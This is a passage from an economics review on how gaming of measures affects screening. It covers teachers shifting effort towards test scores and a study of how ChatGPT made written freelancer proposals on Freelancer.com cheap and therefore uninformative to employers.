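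A measure can rank people more accurately when they distort their work to score well on it. Suppose one teacher can produce 10 units of useful work a year and normally puts 4 into test scores and 6 into everything else. A second can produce 8 units and normally puts 5 into test scores and 3 into everything else. A school that sees only test scores prefers the second teacher, who produces less overall. If tenure depends on scores during probation, both might cut other work to 2 units. Their scores are then 8 and 6, and the school picks the right teacher. Pupils lose 5 units of other work during probation but get a better teacher afterwards.

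Dinerstein and Opper derived three conditions that together guarantee such an improvement. First, all teachers must place a similar value on keeping the job. In the example, if the first teacher cared little about tenure and shifted only 1 unit, the scores would be 5 and 6, and the school would choose wrongly again. Second, the teachers with more to offer must find it relatively easier to raise the measured output, much as able people in Spence's model find education easier. Third, the employer and the teachers must have similar preferences about what to produce. The outcome also depends on whether working harder on one task makes the other harder or easier.

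Dinerstein and Opper estimated that the teachers' response closed 28% of the gap in screening that arises because the employer sees only part of the output. In Frankel and Kartik's example, by contrast, the employer judges workers less accurately when they game a record, because gaming ability is unrelated to the trait the employer wants. Whether gaming makes a measure better or worse depends on how gaming ability relates to that trait, so an employer can't tell from the amount of gaming alone.

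The city changed which evidence counted, but not how carefully anyone looked, and teachers moved their effort towards the evidence that counted. This response to a rule about attention is consistent with rational inattention, but it does not show whether the city chose the measure because the alternatives were harder to assess.

### When writing a good application becomes cheap

Unlike the call centre, spa chain, car factory and New York school studies, where the change was on the principal's side, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies a change on the agents' side. Large language models such as ChatGPT let people write a polished application with almost no effort. The paper uses data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with an asking price and a short written proposal. It compares applications from before and after ChatGPT's release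 at the end of November 2022, using about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job post, with questions such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same freelancer scored zero on these questions. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

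Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job, so employers had good reason to value them. After ChatGPT, tailoring improved the chance of being hired far less, and a high score no longer predicted completion. In April 2023 the freelancing platform introduced its own tool for writing proposals, and among proposals written with it, higher scores were associated with less effort.

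Spence's example shows why this happens. The employer can tell able people from the rest with any cut-off between 1 and 2 units of education. If education costs everyone a tenth as much, the cut-off has to be between 10 and 20 units. A longer degree might provide that, but there is a limit to how well anyone can tailor a proposal for a small coding job. If the best possible proposal is equivalent to 3 units, reaching it costs a less able person 0.3 instead of 3 and raises their pay by 1. Everyone then sends an excellent proposal, and the employer can't use the proposals to identify able people. Perez-Richet and Skreta reached the same conclusion for a regulator's test when faking is free.

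To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, more able freelancers find it easier to write a well-tailored proposal, employers value ability and dislike high prices, and each side correctly anticipates the other. They estimated that employers would pay $52 more for a freelancer whose ability was one standard deviation higher, and that the correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55. Visible characteristics, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

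They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so freelancers could compete only on price and employers could judge them only by their visible characteristics.

| Simulated change when proposals carry no information | Size |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often |
| Average wages | 5% lower |
| Share of jobs filled | 1.5% lower |
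| Freelancers' total gains | 4% lower |
| Employers' total gains | Up by less than 1% |

The most able freelancers lose out partly because employers cannot identify them and partly because they tend to ask for more. The correlation between ability and the cost of doing the job was 0.19, so when employers choose on price, they hire slightly less able freelancers on average. Employers get somewhat lower quality but pay less, which leaves them about as well off. In Spence's example with equal numbers of each type, able workers gain when the signal disappears, because they no longer have to acquire it. On this platform, however, the time saved on writing does not make up for the jobs and wages that freelancers lose.

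These changes in hiring are simulated, not observed. Ability in the model is inferred from prices and effort, assuming that freelancers behaved as the signalling theory requires. The simulation also removes proposals altogether, while real employers can still send private messages or ask for a small trial task. The raw data only partly match the simulation. Winning bids fell by about 5% after ChatGPT's release, as the simulation predicts, but all bids fell by about 4%. The share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder also fell, from 24% to 16%, although competition on price alone should raise it. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which by itself would make the lowest bidder less likely to win.

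ChatGPT made manipulation easier, which is a separate matter from how closely employers read. Even an employer with λ = 0, who read every proposal perfectly, would learn no more from proposals that everyone can write equally well. An employer with a high λ and an employer with worthless evidence both stop responding to what applicants write, but completion records distinguish the two explanations. If employers had only become less attentive, well-tailored proposals would still have predicted job completion, and after ChatGPT they did not. The larger number of applications may also have strained employers' attention, but the simulation leaves that out.

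### What nobody has measured together

None of these studies directly measures all three of a principal's attention, an agent's manipulation and the principal's resulting belief about the agent. The call-centre firm measured cheating, but the experiment set how often the firm checked for it. Bartoš and colleagues measured attention directly, but the applicants in their study could not manipulate anything. The factory experiment recorded managers' evaluations, which are close to beliefs, but did not separate real improvement from better behaviour during visits.

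The Hamburg game comes closest, since Almog and Martin observed the sellers' mimicry and asked buyers how common they thought it was. But they inferred buyers' attention from their mistakes, and buyers' beliefs about each product from their choices. Sellers also paid nothing to mimic, and each product's quality lasted only one round, whereas a worker's ability lasts and an employer learns about it over time.

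The gap matters because different theories can predict the same manipulation. In the earlier example of a record that workers can game, they game it just as much when the employer reads it carefully and keeps a promise to discount it as when the employer reads it carelessly. Only the accuracy of the employer's belief differs, so a researcher who observed only the workers could not tell which employer they faced.

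Freelancer.com already has much of the data such a study would need. It records which applications an employer clicks on, the text of each proposal, and whether the hired freelancer completed the job. It lacks data on employers' beliefs, but could collect them by asking employers, before they hire, how likely each applicant they have looked at is to finish the job.
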